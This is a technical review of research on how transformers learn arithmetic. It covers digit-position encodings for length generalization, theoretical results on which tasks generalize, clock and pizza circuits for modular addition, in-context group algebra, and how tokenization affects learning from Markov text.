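
### Counting digits within each number

Labels double the length of the answer. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) puts the same information into the vectors instead. Its Abacus embeddings count the digits within each number, starting again at every new number. With the lowest digit first, 347 + 231 = 578 is written as 743 + 132 = 875. The three units digits all get the vector for position 1, the tens digits the vector for position 2 and the hundreds digits the vector for position 3. Attention can then find both input digits by their place in the number. The method depends on having the lowest digit first,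 because otherwise the 6 in 653 and the 4 in 49 would share a vector despite having different place values.

In training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100, which is the same for all the numbers in a batch. A standard network trained on sums of up to 20 digits reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. A version that ran its layers repeatedly and fed the input back in at each stage reached 99.1 per cent. Both figures are averages over three runs.

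Some of the networks could still add 120-digit numbers. The trained vectors end at about that point, since a 20-digit number whose count starts at 100 reaches 119. Labels have a similar limit. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used a list of 102 labels and tested numbers of up to 100 digits. In both methods, every mark in the long test sums also appears in training, but no training problem contains as many of them at once.

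### Coupled positions

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed nearly the same idea independently. They give all digits of equal place value the same position number. Their example is 653 + 49 = 702. They pad the numbers to 653 + 049 = 0702 and reverse only the answer. If the numbering happens to start at 6, the tokens get these position numbers:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
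|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the network has written 2 and 0 and must now write the 7. Its current token is the 0, which has position number 7. The hundreds digits it has to add, 6 and 0, both have position number 6. To find the carry, it can look at the tokens numbered 7, which are the tens digits 5 and 4 and the 0 it has just written. The tens digits add up to 9, but the written digit is 0, so a carry must have come in from the units and another must go out to the hundreds. The next digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. In every column, however long the sum is, the digits to add have a position number one lower than the current token's, and the digits that determine the carry have the same number as the current token.

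The attention patterns of a trained network fit this account. In a network with one layer and two heads, trained on sums of up to five digits, one head attended mainly to the two digits to be added and the other to the three that determine the carry. Cho and colleagues had built almost the same patterns by hand to prove that such a network can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the network's internal vectors. With d = 37, the limit is 1,022 digits. Without any positional information, a one-layer network writes the same first digit however the earlier tokens are shuffled. Cho and colleagues calculate that it can get at most 6.2 per cent of three-digit sums right.

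The table compares how far coupled positions and labels with FIRE generalize. For labels, it shows the best run at each training length. For coupled positions, it shows the longest sums on which the median of eight runs exceeded 95 per cent accuracy.

| Longest numbers in training (digits) | Labels with FIRE | Coupled positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 | 25 | 135 |
| 30 | 45 | 200 |
| 40 | 100 | 200 |

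The longest test in these experiments used 200-digit numbers, and training on up to 160 digits extended the range to 500. Coupled positions do better than labels even though they were judged by the median run, which is a harder standard than the best run. This may be partly because the network gets the digit and its mark in a single vector, whereas with labels it has to connect two neighbouring tokens and also write the next label. However, for each run Cho and colleagues kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. The networks never trained on sums that long, but selecting versions this way probably makes the results look more reliable than they would be for someone who had only short sums.

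### What changes with the random seed

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks with labels and FIRE, varying only the starting weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly. On longer sums, the best network was near perfect at 100 digits, while the worst scored 0 per cent at 90, according to McLeish and colleagues' description of the same results.

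A further experiment combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. Accuracy on long sums varied widely with the data order even when the starting weights were the same, though much less for some starting weights than for others. It also rose and fell during training while accuracy on short sums stayed the same. Stronger weight decay helped slightly, but a network ten times larger was no more consistent.

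These results show that an encoding greatly affects how likely a network is to generalize but doesn't determine which algorithm it learns. No run generalized without labels, while several did with them. The ten networks had the same encoding, architecture and data, and their training losses didn't predict which would generalize.

The spread in accuracy may exaggerate the differences between the algorithms, though, because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A network that gets each digit right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets about 90 per cent of 100-digit sums right. At 99 per cent per digit, this falls to 37 per cent, and at 95 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Two networks could therefore follow the same procedure with slightly different precision and get very different scores. In the runs that generalized, more than 90 per cent of the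 wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and the errors showed no systematic pattern, which suggests a sound procedure with occasional slips. Networks with other positional encodings often failed to identify where the sum began or ended and stopped too early, which more precise arithmetic wouldn't fix.

### Which tasks generalize in length

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting on which tasks a transformer will generalize to longer inputs. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLPs can do. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In their restricted version, RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but it can't halve a position or add two positions together.

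According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalize in length if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can represent the correct next-token rule for inputs of every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can express that rule.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

The conjecture fits the experiments. Networks generalized well on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have short programs. They failed on addition, parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even) and copying strings with repeated symbols.

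The two copying tasks show why labels help. If every symbol is unique, the network can search the original string for the symbol it just wrote and copy the next one. In a string like abaab, a appears three times, so the network has to keep track of its position. Addition has the same difficulty because digits repeat. Labels give each column a unique symbol, so the network can find its place as easily as it does when copying unique symbols.

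Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also used the conjecture to change the parity task so that networks could handle longer inputs. They labelled the input bits and had the network write the label of each 1, along with whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All the networks trained on up to 40 bits then solved 50-bit problems perfectly. But writing out steps made networks worse at finding the most frequent symbol when no short program could produce those steps.

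The conjecture has two practical weaknesses. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and the conjecture doesn't predict how far a network will generalize. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a further doubt by arguing that a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so a short program for a task doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it easily.

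### From a conjecture to proofs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the conjecture precise enough to prove results. It used C-RASP, a language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition and then compare, add or subtract the counts. The paper's version can also use local position information, such as "the previous token", and periodic information, such as "every second token".

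The main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is nearly the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers and the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program of this kind solves the task, then from some n onwards the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n. This is because the program's existence limits how complex the chosen transformers can be, which leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm eventually fails on some training input, so only correct ones remain once n is large enough.

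Huang, Yang and colleagues also proved that adding n-digit numbers and copying arbitrary strings are outside the class. If one person holds the first half of an input of length 2N and another holds the second half, then for any task in the class, the first person only needs to send a number of bits proportional to log N for the second to complete the computation. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires information about all N symbols, so no program in the class can do it for every length. The proof covers unmarked addition with ordinary learned position encodings or no position encodings. It doesn't apply to Abacus embeddings or coupled positions, which build the alignment of digits into the input.

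The theory predicted the experimental results well. Among 17 simple formal languages, the team found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, transformers generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that whether a transformer can generalize to longer inputs is a finer distinction than whether it can express a task. For example, one can construct a transformer that copies strings of any fixed length, but it is still unlikely to generalize to longer ones.

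The theorem doesn't say how long the training inputs have to be, and later work showed that no algorithm can compute a bound on this length for C-RASP in general. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, found bounds for two restricted versions of C-RASP. The number of training examples that guarantees generalization grows at most exponentially with the size of the shortest program, whereas the previous bound was doubly exponential.

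This helps explain an apparent counterexample. Parity has no C-RASP program in general, but it has one if the string can contain at most k occurrences of the symbol being counted. The theory therefore predicts generalization for any fixed k, yet transformers fail at k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program for this restricted parity grows with k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. Checking whether a string contains more than k occurrences needs a program that grows only with log k, which makes the bound polynomial. In their experiments, transformers generalized much better on this second task. The comparison suggests that program size matters in practice, as originally conjectured, although an upper bound can't prove that the network needs exponentially many examples for restricted parity.

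### Whether the encoding supplies the algorithm

One objection to labels and coupled positions is that they build in the solution, since a person works out which digits belong together and the network only has to add them. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, argue that these methods are specific to addition and may not carry over to other tasks. Cho and colleagues describe their aim as putting the known structure of a task into the network, and they leave tasks with unknown structure to future work.

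The objection is fair as far as alignment goes. A network that adds 200-digit numbers with coupled positions has learned the addition table, the carry rule and how to use the marks, but not how to find digits of equal place value in ordinary text. The experiments still show that alignment was the main obstacle and that the rest of the procedure works on numbers far longer than those in training.

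The same marks can serve several tasks. Abacus embeddings only require counting the digits in each number, so they can be assigned without knowing the operation. McLeish and colleagues used them to train a single network that generalized on both addition and subtraction. Other networks multiplied numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly, although Cho and colleagues note that they generalized poorly to longer ones.

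Results on sorting were mixed. After training on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, networks had to sort either longer numbers or longer lists:

| Test | FIRE (%) | Abacus (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 |
| Both longer | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Abacus embeddings mark each digit's position within its number, which helps a model handle longer numbers. They don't mark positions within a list, and they make the model worse at handling longer lists. Combining them with FIRE keeps most of the benefit of each, but the combination almost always fails when the numbers and the lists are both longer. McLeish and colleagues proposed such combinations for general language models but did not test them on ordinary text.

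Cho and colleagues also applied coupling to other tasks, including multiplying a long number by a two-digit one and copying, where networks trained on 40 symbols handled 300. For a Minesweeper-like puzzle, they gave each cell a row number and a column number. Networks trained on boards of up to 9 by 9 were more than 98 per cent accurate on boards of up to 12 by 12. Each task needed its own numbering scheme, so these results show that the method is flexible but don't resolve the objection.

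*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture instead. Its model applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. This improved length generalization over the paper's baselines on tasks including addition and parity. The repetition gives the network a loop, which RASP-L lacks, but someone still has to choose how the number of repetitions depends on the problem.

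### Turing programs

Hou and colleagues put the structure into the written steps. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape of symbols and changes one cell at a time. A Turing program writes out a computation in the same style, with each line copying the previous one apart from a few small changes. In this format, the lines for 347 + 28 are:

- 347+28
- 34h+2i(1,5)
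- 3e+c(0,75)
- d+^(0,375)

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the network is working on. In the second line, h and i are 7 and 8, which add up to 15, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and a result digit of 5. The next line drops those two digits and marks the 4 and the 2. With the carry, they add up to 7, which goes in front of the 5. In the last line, the ^ shows that the second number has no digits left.

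The network mostly has to copy, and Hou and colleagues chose a positional encoding that works well for copying. Some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while the others attend to all of them but get no position signal. The network can presumably find its place in the previous line by matching the last few symbols it wrote. After training on up to 50 digits, this approach reached 98 per cent accuracy when adding 100-digit numbers and 97 per cent when multiplying them by numbers of one or three digits. It also worked for randomly chosen Turing machines, on inputs about twice as long as those in training. Results still varied considerably across five random seeds, though less than in Zhou, Alon and colleagues' experiments.

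This answers the complaint that the method works only for addition, since any algorithm can be written as a Turing program. The complaint about building in the solution still applies, because someone has to write the program for each task and the training examples show every step. The steps also use many tokens, because each line repeats the remaining digits and the answer so far. A 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens.

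In principle, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out any computation. But in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that if such a transformer has a fixed set of symbols and a standard positional encoding, the theory guarantees length generalization only for problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Transformers without written steps are also limited to this class. Hou and colleagues' results don't contradict this, since generalizing to twice the length is much weaker than generalizing to every length.

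The limit disappears if the set of symbols can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues generalize the labels used for addition by giving each cell of the tape its own "signpost" token. The network can then find a cell by its signpost however long the tape is. It also has to know what the cell currently contains, but transformers also generalize poorly when they have to find the most recent of several entries. The written steps therefore record each change, such as "from 0 to 1", and leave out steps where nothing changes. The network can work out the current value by counting the changes. If a cell started at 0 and has changed from 0 to 1 twice and from 1 to 0 once, it now contains 1.

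Kraus and colleagues proved that, with this format, the idealized learner can generalize to longer inputs on any computation a Turing machine can perform. In experiments, models using ordinary written steps didn't generalize on parity, logical formulas or sequences of permutations, while signposts and recorded changes improved the results. However, the proof requires an unlimited supply of signposts, and a real tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary.

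## Symbols with a fixed meaning and symbols whose meaning changes

A number token such as 7 always stands for the same number, so the network can store facts about that number, such as whether it is odd, in the token's vector. In labelled addition, the label b can mark the tens in one sum and the thousands in the next. When a token's meaning changes with every sequence, its vector can't hold such facts, and the network has to infer what the token stands for from the rest of the sequence.

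### Adding by rotation

Most research on tokens with fixed meanings uses modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Every number from 0 to p − 1 has its own token, and the network reads two of them and writes one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. Many of them placed the numbers on circles, much like the periodic features in language models. On a circle with frequency k, the number n has the coordinates

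(cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/p

The network can then add b to a by turning the point for a through the angle wb. Two standard identities give the new coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

On a clock face, p is 12 and each number is 30° from the next. For 10 + 3, the number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of the number 1. Wrapping around needs no extra step because 390° and 30° are the same angle.

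To choose its output, the network gives each candidate c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. With p = 59 and k = 1, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.994. With k = 17, neighbouring numbers are more than 100° apart, but numbers that differ by 7 are only 6° apart. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap between the right answer and the rest. With k = 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and no other number scores above 2. The frequencies a network learns depend on its random starting weights, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

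The numbers on a circle can be in any order, as long as each token keeps its place. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned modular multiplication with the same kind of circle, but with the numbers ordered as powers of one number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, after which they repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. This is equivalent to an exponent of 1 because the cycle has length four, so the answer is 2¹, or 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

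### The clock and the pizza

The rotation identities multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention in an ordinary transformer can do this multiplication because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on another token. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described it in a one-layer transformer.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention weights were constant, so that attention could only add the two vectors together. These networks also solved the task, but by a procedure that the team named the pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

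½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

The same holds for the sines, so the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the answer's angle. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the midpoint is at 15°, which doubles to 30°, or 1. For 6 + 7, which also gives 1, the midpoint is at 195°, which doubles to 390°, or 30° again. Each answer has two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name.

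The network's neurons can double the angle without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and absolute values are easy to build from ordinary neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every possible input but did not explain how the neurons produce it.

Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm can't determine the sum from a circle on which the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. More generally, the pizza algorithm's score for each candidate answer is the clock algorithm's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite. The network can compensate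 by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to test which procedure a network follows. They measured whether the output responds in the same way to small changes in either input vector, as it should if the network adds the two. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the right answer's score is of the distance between the inputs. Finally, they kept only the six main directions of the number vectors, which correspond to three circles.

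| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the responses to a and b | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Independence from the distance between a and b | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's output scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Networks that blended constant and ordinary attention switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a larger share.

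Fixed tokens don't guarantee circular number vectors, however. Of the transformers that solved the task, only 34 per cent of those with one layer met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circularity, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the number vectors lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and how those networks add is still largely unexplained.

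### One mechanism or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a network split addition modulo 10 into separate additions modulo 2 and 5. A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, but a network can do something similar with circles of different frequencies. Each neuron is active when the answer lies in one stretch of the circle for its frequency, and neurons with other frequencies narrow down the answer until one candidate stands out. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and found that clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention all followed this pattern.

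A network with one hidden layer learned every possible frequency when it received each number as a one-hot vector, which would be 29 frequencies for p = 59. Networks that used a learned vector for each number, or that had more layers, learned far fewer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the pure clock doesn't occur naturally. They modelled each neuron's input as a wave in a plus a wave in b, and proved that the neurons of one frequency form the pizza's disc if the two waves are always aligned. If the waves are not aligned, the neurons form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. They trained hundreds of networks, and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure from those with constant attention. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published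 as an example of a clock had the disc. The torus appeared when a network without attention received the two number vectors side by side instead of added together.

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, because they measured the network's output, while the disc describes the input to the first layer of neurons. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025), by the same group, reports that both kinds of network have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers and in the output. On this account, the difference between 0.17 and 0.85 is one of degree. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, and McCracken and colleagues say that very different circuits can carry out their abstract algorithm. In either case, the network relies on every number having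 a fixed place on a circle.

### Tokens that get a new meaning in every sequence

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses symbols without a fixed meaning. Its task is based on groups. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse. The training data included the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements, which work exactly like modular addition, and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon, where the order of the two elements can change the result.

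Each training sequence has 200 facts of the form ab=c. All sequences use the same 16 letters, but each is built from one or more sampled groups whose elements are assigned to letters at random. The letter d might stand for 1 in one sequence and for a reflection of the square in the next. The main network had four layers with eight attention heads each and learned by ordinary next-token prediction on sequences of about 1,000 tokens.

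A short sequence shows what the network can do without knowing what the letters stand for. Suppose it contains these five facts:

dd=m, dm=b, kb=b, mb=d, mk=m

The table lists five possible next questions, each with a different strategy. The accuracies are for longer sequences of 50 facts, which Todd and colleagues built to test one strategy at a time.

| Question | Strategy | Reasoning | Answer | Accuracy (%) |
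|---|---|---|---|---|
| dm= | Copying | The sequence contains dm=b | b | 100.0 |
| md= | Commutative copying | The sequence contains dm=b | b | 98.0 |
| kd= | Identity | kb=b, so k leaves other elements unchanged | d | 99.0 |
| mm= | Elimination | mb=d, mk=m and dm=b rule out d, m and b | k | 97.0 |
| bb= | Associativity | bb = (dm)b = d(mb) = dd = m | m | 60.2 |

Elimination works as in a sudoku. In a group, combining m with different elements always gives different results, so each answer can appear only once among the facts that start with m and only once among those with m second. The network also has to identify which letters belong to the same group as m, a set that Todd and colleagues call the closure.

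When a sequence contains 200 facts, a network can answer about 90 per cent of the questions by copying, because the answer appears in the sequence either directly or with the letters swapped. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested questions for which neither form was present. Accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly, and became nearly perfect for sequences with many facts.

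The networks do worst on questions that require associativity. Accuracy on those questions fell to 40 per cent with 200 facts, and ranged from 52 to 88 per cent across other networks large enough to learn the task. Some of the correct answers may not come from associativity. In the bb= example, eliminating b and d leaves k and m, so a network that guessed between them would be right half the time.

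The known rules also don't fully explain the network's overall accuracy. When copying is impossible, the identity and elimination rules can settle 67.8 per cent of the questions, averaged across sequence lengths, but the network gets 87.3 per cent right. Associativity could settle another 16.9 per cent, nearly enough to close the gap, but the network isn't good at using it. Part of the difference must therefore come from either guessing among a few remaining candidates or a strategy that nobody has identified.

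### Heads that copy and heads that rule answers out

To find out how the network copies, Todd and colleagues patched each attention head's output from sequences that contained the answer into sequences that did not. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. That head also had the strongest effect for commutative copying, at 0.48.

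This head copies an answer whether or not it is valid. In the symmetry groups, ab and ba often differ, so copying the swapped fact can give the wrong answer. When only the swapped fact was available in those groups, the letter the head promoted most was correct 32.5 per cent of the time, but 97 per cent of the time it was the letter the head attended to most. When Todd and colleagues inserted a false copy of a fact next to the true one, the head promoted both answers.

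The identity rule combines two steps. For a question like kd=, one head promotes both k and d, and the copying head suppresses k if earlier facts show that it is the identity. Todd and colleagues triggered this behaviour artificially on questions that did not involve the identity by shifting the activations in the last attention layer along a single direction. The network answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2 per cent of the time. When they also planted a false fact suggesting that the first letter was the identity, the network gave the second letter 96.1 per cent of the time.

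For elimination, the team trained one small subspace of the activations to carry the set of possible answers and another to carry the excluded ones. Swapping the possible-answer subspace between two sequences changed the network's answer as predicted 99.8 per cent of the time. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the result for the copying head, because the training selected the subspace for producing this effect. However, the attention patterns also support the elimination mechanism. One head attends mainly to the answers of facts that share the question's first letter and lowers their scores, and another does the same for the second letter.

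These strategies carry over to new groups. The network was nearly perfect on the three eight-element groups missing from its training data. It also did well on semigroups, which are associative but may lack an identity and inverses. The strategies above don't easily explain this, because elimination isn't generally valid in semigroups. Without copying, the network got at most 50 per cent right on quasigroups, where elimination is valid but associativity may fail, and almost nothing right on structures with no rules. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent on quasigroup questions that elimination alone could settle, so it evidently applies this rule whether or not the structure is a group.

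### Changing only the meaning of the tokens

Todd and colleagues contrast these strategies with the circles that others found in networks with fixed tokens. But the two settings differ in more than token meaning. In ordinary modular addition, the network receives two numbers and no solved examples, so it has nothing to copy. In-context algebra provides up to 200 solved examples, most of which make calculation unnecessary. Its groups are also much smaller, and some of them don't work like addition.

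Changing the tokens' meaning doesn't rule out rotation either. From the five facts in the example, a network could infer that k, d, m and b behave like 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4, place them on a circle in a middle layer, and add by rotation from there. The experiment shows that a network can solve most of this task without doing this, but it doesn't establish that the changing meanings caused it to learn other strategies.

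*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial control, because its network was also given solved examples but the number tokens kept their meaning. Each sequence had up to 32 examples of a rule z = ax + by modulo 29, from which the network had to infer the rule. Only the hidden multipliers a and b changed between sequences. Circles still formed, and in one attention head the pairs (x, y) lay on a circle of circles, with the numbers ordered as powers of 27.

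The two-layer version mostly answered by scaling a single example. If x = 2 and y = 3 gave 11, then x = 4 and y = 6 must give 22, whatever the multipliers are. A four-layer version could also combine several examples. A long context full of examples therefore doesn't by itself prevent circles. But these networks couldn't copy most answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of token meaning from that of having answers to copy.

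Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison using ordinary text in *Lexinvariant Language Models*. They trained two kinds of transformer, each with 150 million parameters, on the same data. One used normal token vectors. The other gave each character a new random vector in every sequence, so it had to treat "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as the same text. After 511 characters, the standard model's perplexity was 2.00, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely characters. The other model's perplexity was 3.38, equivalent to choosing among three or four.

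The second model got this close by deciphering the text. A small probe trained on its activations recovered the key of a substitution cipher with 99.6 per cent precision by the end of a sequence. So a network whose tokens change meaning may reconstruct the fixed meanings and then use what it has learned about them. This is easy in English because each letter has a distinctive pattern of use. The elements of a group can be harder to tell apart. In the five-fact example, every fact fits equally well if the meanings of d and b are swapped, so that d stands for 3 and b for 1.

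Random vectors also made the model better at using the context. On a task where it had to look up a symbol in a list of random pairs, it got 91.8 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for the standard model. Part of this advantage may come from the test, since strings of random symbols look much less like the standard model's training data. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) applies a similar idea to only part of the vocabulary. Its transformer treats some symbols as interchangeable names, so that it can handle new ones after training.

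*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) kept the task and architecture the same and varied only whether tokens kept their learned vectors. A small network had to tell whether a word in a short sentence was a noun or an adjective, which it could do by memorizing each word's class or by inferring it from the word's position. With ordinary training, the network could at first classify words with completely new vectors, but it lost this ability as it memorized the vocabulary. When the researchers repeatedly reset the token vectors during training, the ability lasted. When they stopped the resets partway through, the network memorized common words and still used position for rare ones.

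An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers to label handwritten characters and varied how many different labels each character could have. A character kept one label within a sequence but could get another in the next. The more labels each character had, the more the network relied on the examples in the sequence.

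These experiments give good evidence that changing meanings make networks rely less on memorized facts and more on the context. But none of them involves arithmetic or identifies the circuits responsible, so they can't confirm that changing meanings replace circles with copying and elimination. To test this directly, one could train Todd and colleagues' network on the same kind of sequences with every group element permanently assigned to its own token, and then look for circles. This would take 76 tokens instead of 16. It would also make memorization easy, because the eleven training groups have only 580 products in total, so the test would need larger groups or products withheld from training.

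## Merging characters into larger tokens

In ordinary text, byte-pair encoding merges frequent strings of letters into tokens that can be as long as whole words. Research on artificial text suggests that this merging makes prediction much easier to learn. However, it hinders models in tests of spelling and letter counting.

### Predicting a two-letter text

A Markov source of order k produces random text in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the previous k symbols. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *An Analysis of Tokenization*, trained transformers on a simple kind, where only the symbol k places back matters. A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*. In one experiment, k is 2 and each letter differs from the one two places back with probability 0.8. If the letters are a and b, the text tends to run abbaabba, with occasional breaks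 in the pattern.

A model that follows this rule has an average loss of 0.8 · log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 · log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits per letter, the lowest possible. A unigram model predicts each symbol from its overall frequency alone, without using the context. Both letters are equally common, so it gives each a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit per letter.

Suppose we cut the text into blocks of four letters and make each of the 16 possible blocks a token. The four possible pairs of first two letters are equally likely, so abba has a frequency of ¼ · 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.16. The blocks aabb, baab and bbaa are just as common. The eight blocks with one slip have a frequency of 0.04 each, and the four with two slips 0.01 each. A unigram model over these tokens still ignores the context, but its loss is 3.44 bits per token, or 0.86 per letter, which is halfway between the unigram loss on single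 letters and the best possible loss.

The model improves because the frequencies of the blocks reflect the rule. It still can't predict the first two letters of each block, which depend on letters in the previous token. With longer blocks, these letters make up a smaller share of the text:

loss per letter = h + (k/r) · (H − h)

Here r is the block length, h is the lowest possible loss (0.72) and H is the unigram loss on single letters (1). Rajaraman and colleagues derived the formula for k = 1, and the same reasoning extends it to this source.

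| Letters per token | Possible tokens | Unigram loss per letter (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.76 |

Fixed blocks become impractical when the patterns are long. For a first-order source that changes letter only once in a thousand steps, getting within twice the lowest possible loss takes blocks of 87 letters, which means about 10²⁶ tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a tokenizer based on Lempel-Ziv-Welch compression, which learns its vocabulary from data, needs only about a million tokens. It uses them for strings that occur in the data, such as long runs of the same letter. Their result for a variant of byte-pair encoding is weaker. As the vocabulary grows, their upper bound on its unigram loss approaches twice the optimum.

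In the experiment with the second-order source, transformers that read single letters stayed at the unigram loss throughout training, whatever their depth, width or number of attention heads. With a byte-pair vocabulary of ten tokens, much smaller networks came close to the lowest possible loss. A network with a 20-token vocabulary predicted nearly the same distribution at almost every position, so it was still mostly a unigram model. It probably used some context too, since using 16 fixed blocks as tokens would close only half the gap between the unigram loss and the lowest possible loss. But the tokenizer evidently captured much of the dependence between letters, so the network mainly had to learn how common each token was.

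### Why networks that read single letters get stuck

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) had already found this failure in *Attention with Markov* and analysed it for single-layer networks on first-order sources. Let p be the probability that b follows a, and q the probability that a follows b. If the network uses the same vectors to read and write tokens and p + q is greater than 1, training can end in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The output weights are close to zero there, so the network's predictions don't depend on the input and match each letter's overall frequency. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the network gives b a probability of 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.38 after an a, instead of the correct 0.5.

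Using separate vectors for reading and writing removes this minimum. In the experiments, networks with two or more layers also escaped it, after their loss levelled off at the unigram value for a while.

Neither change was enough for second-order sources, but limiting how far back attention could reach helped. A single-layer network learned the rule when it could attend to the last 40 letters, but predicted from letter frequencies when it could attend to the last 100. This may be because attention starts out spread fairly evenly over the letters it can reach. Averaging over many letters shows how common each letter is, but the letter two places back contributes very little to the average.

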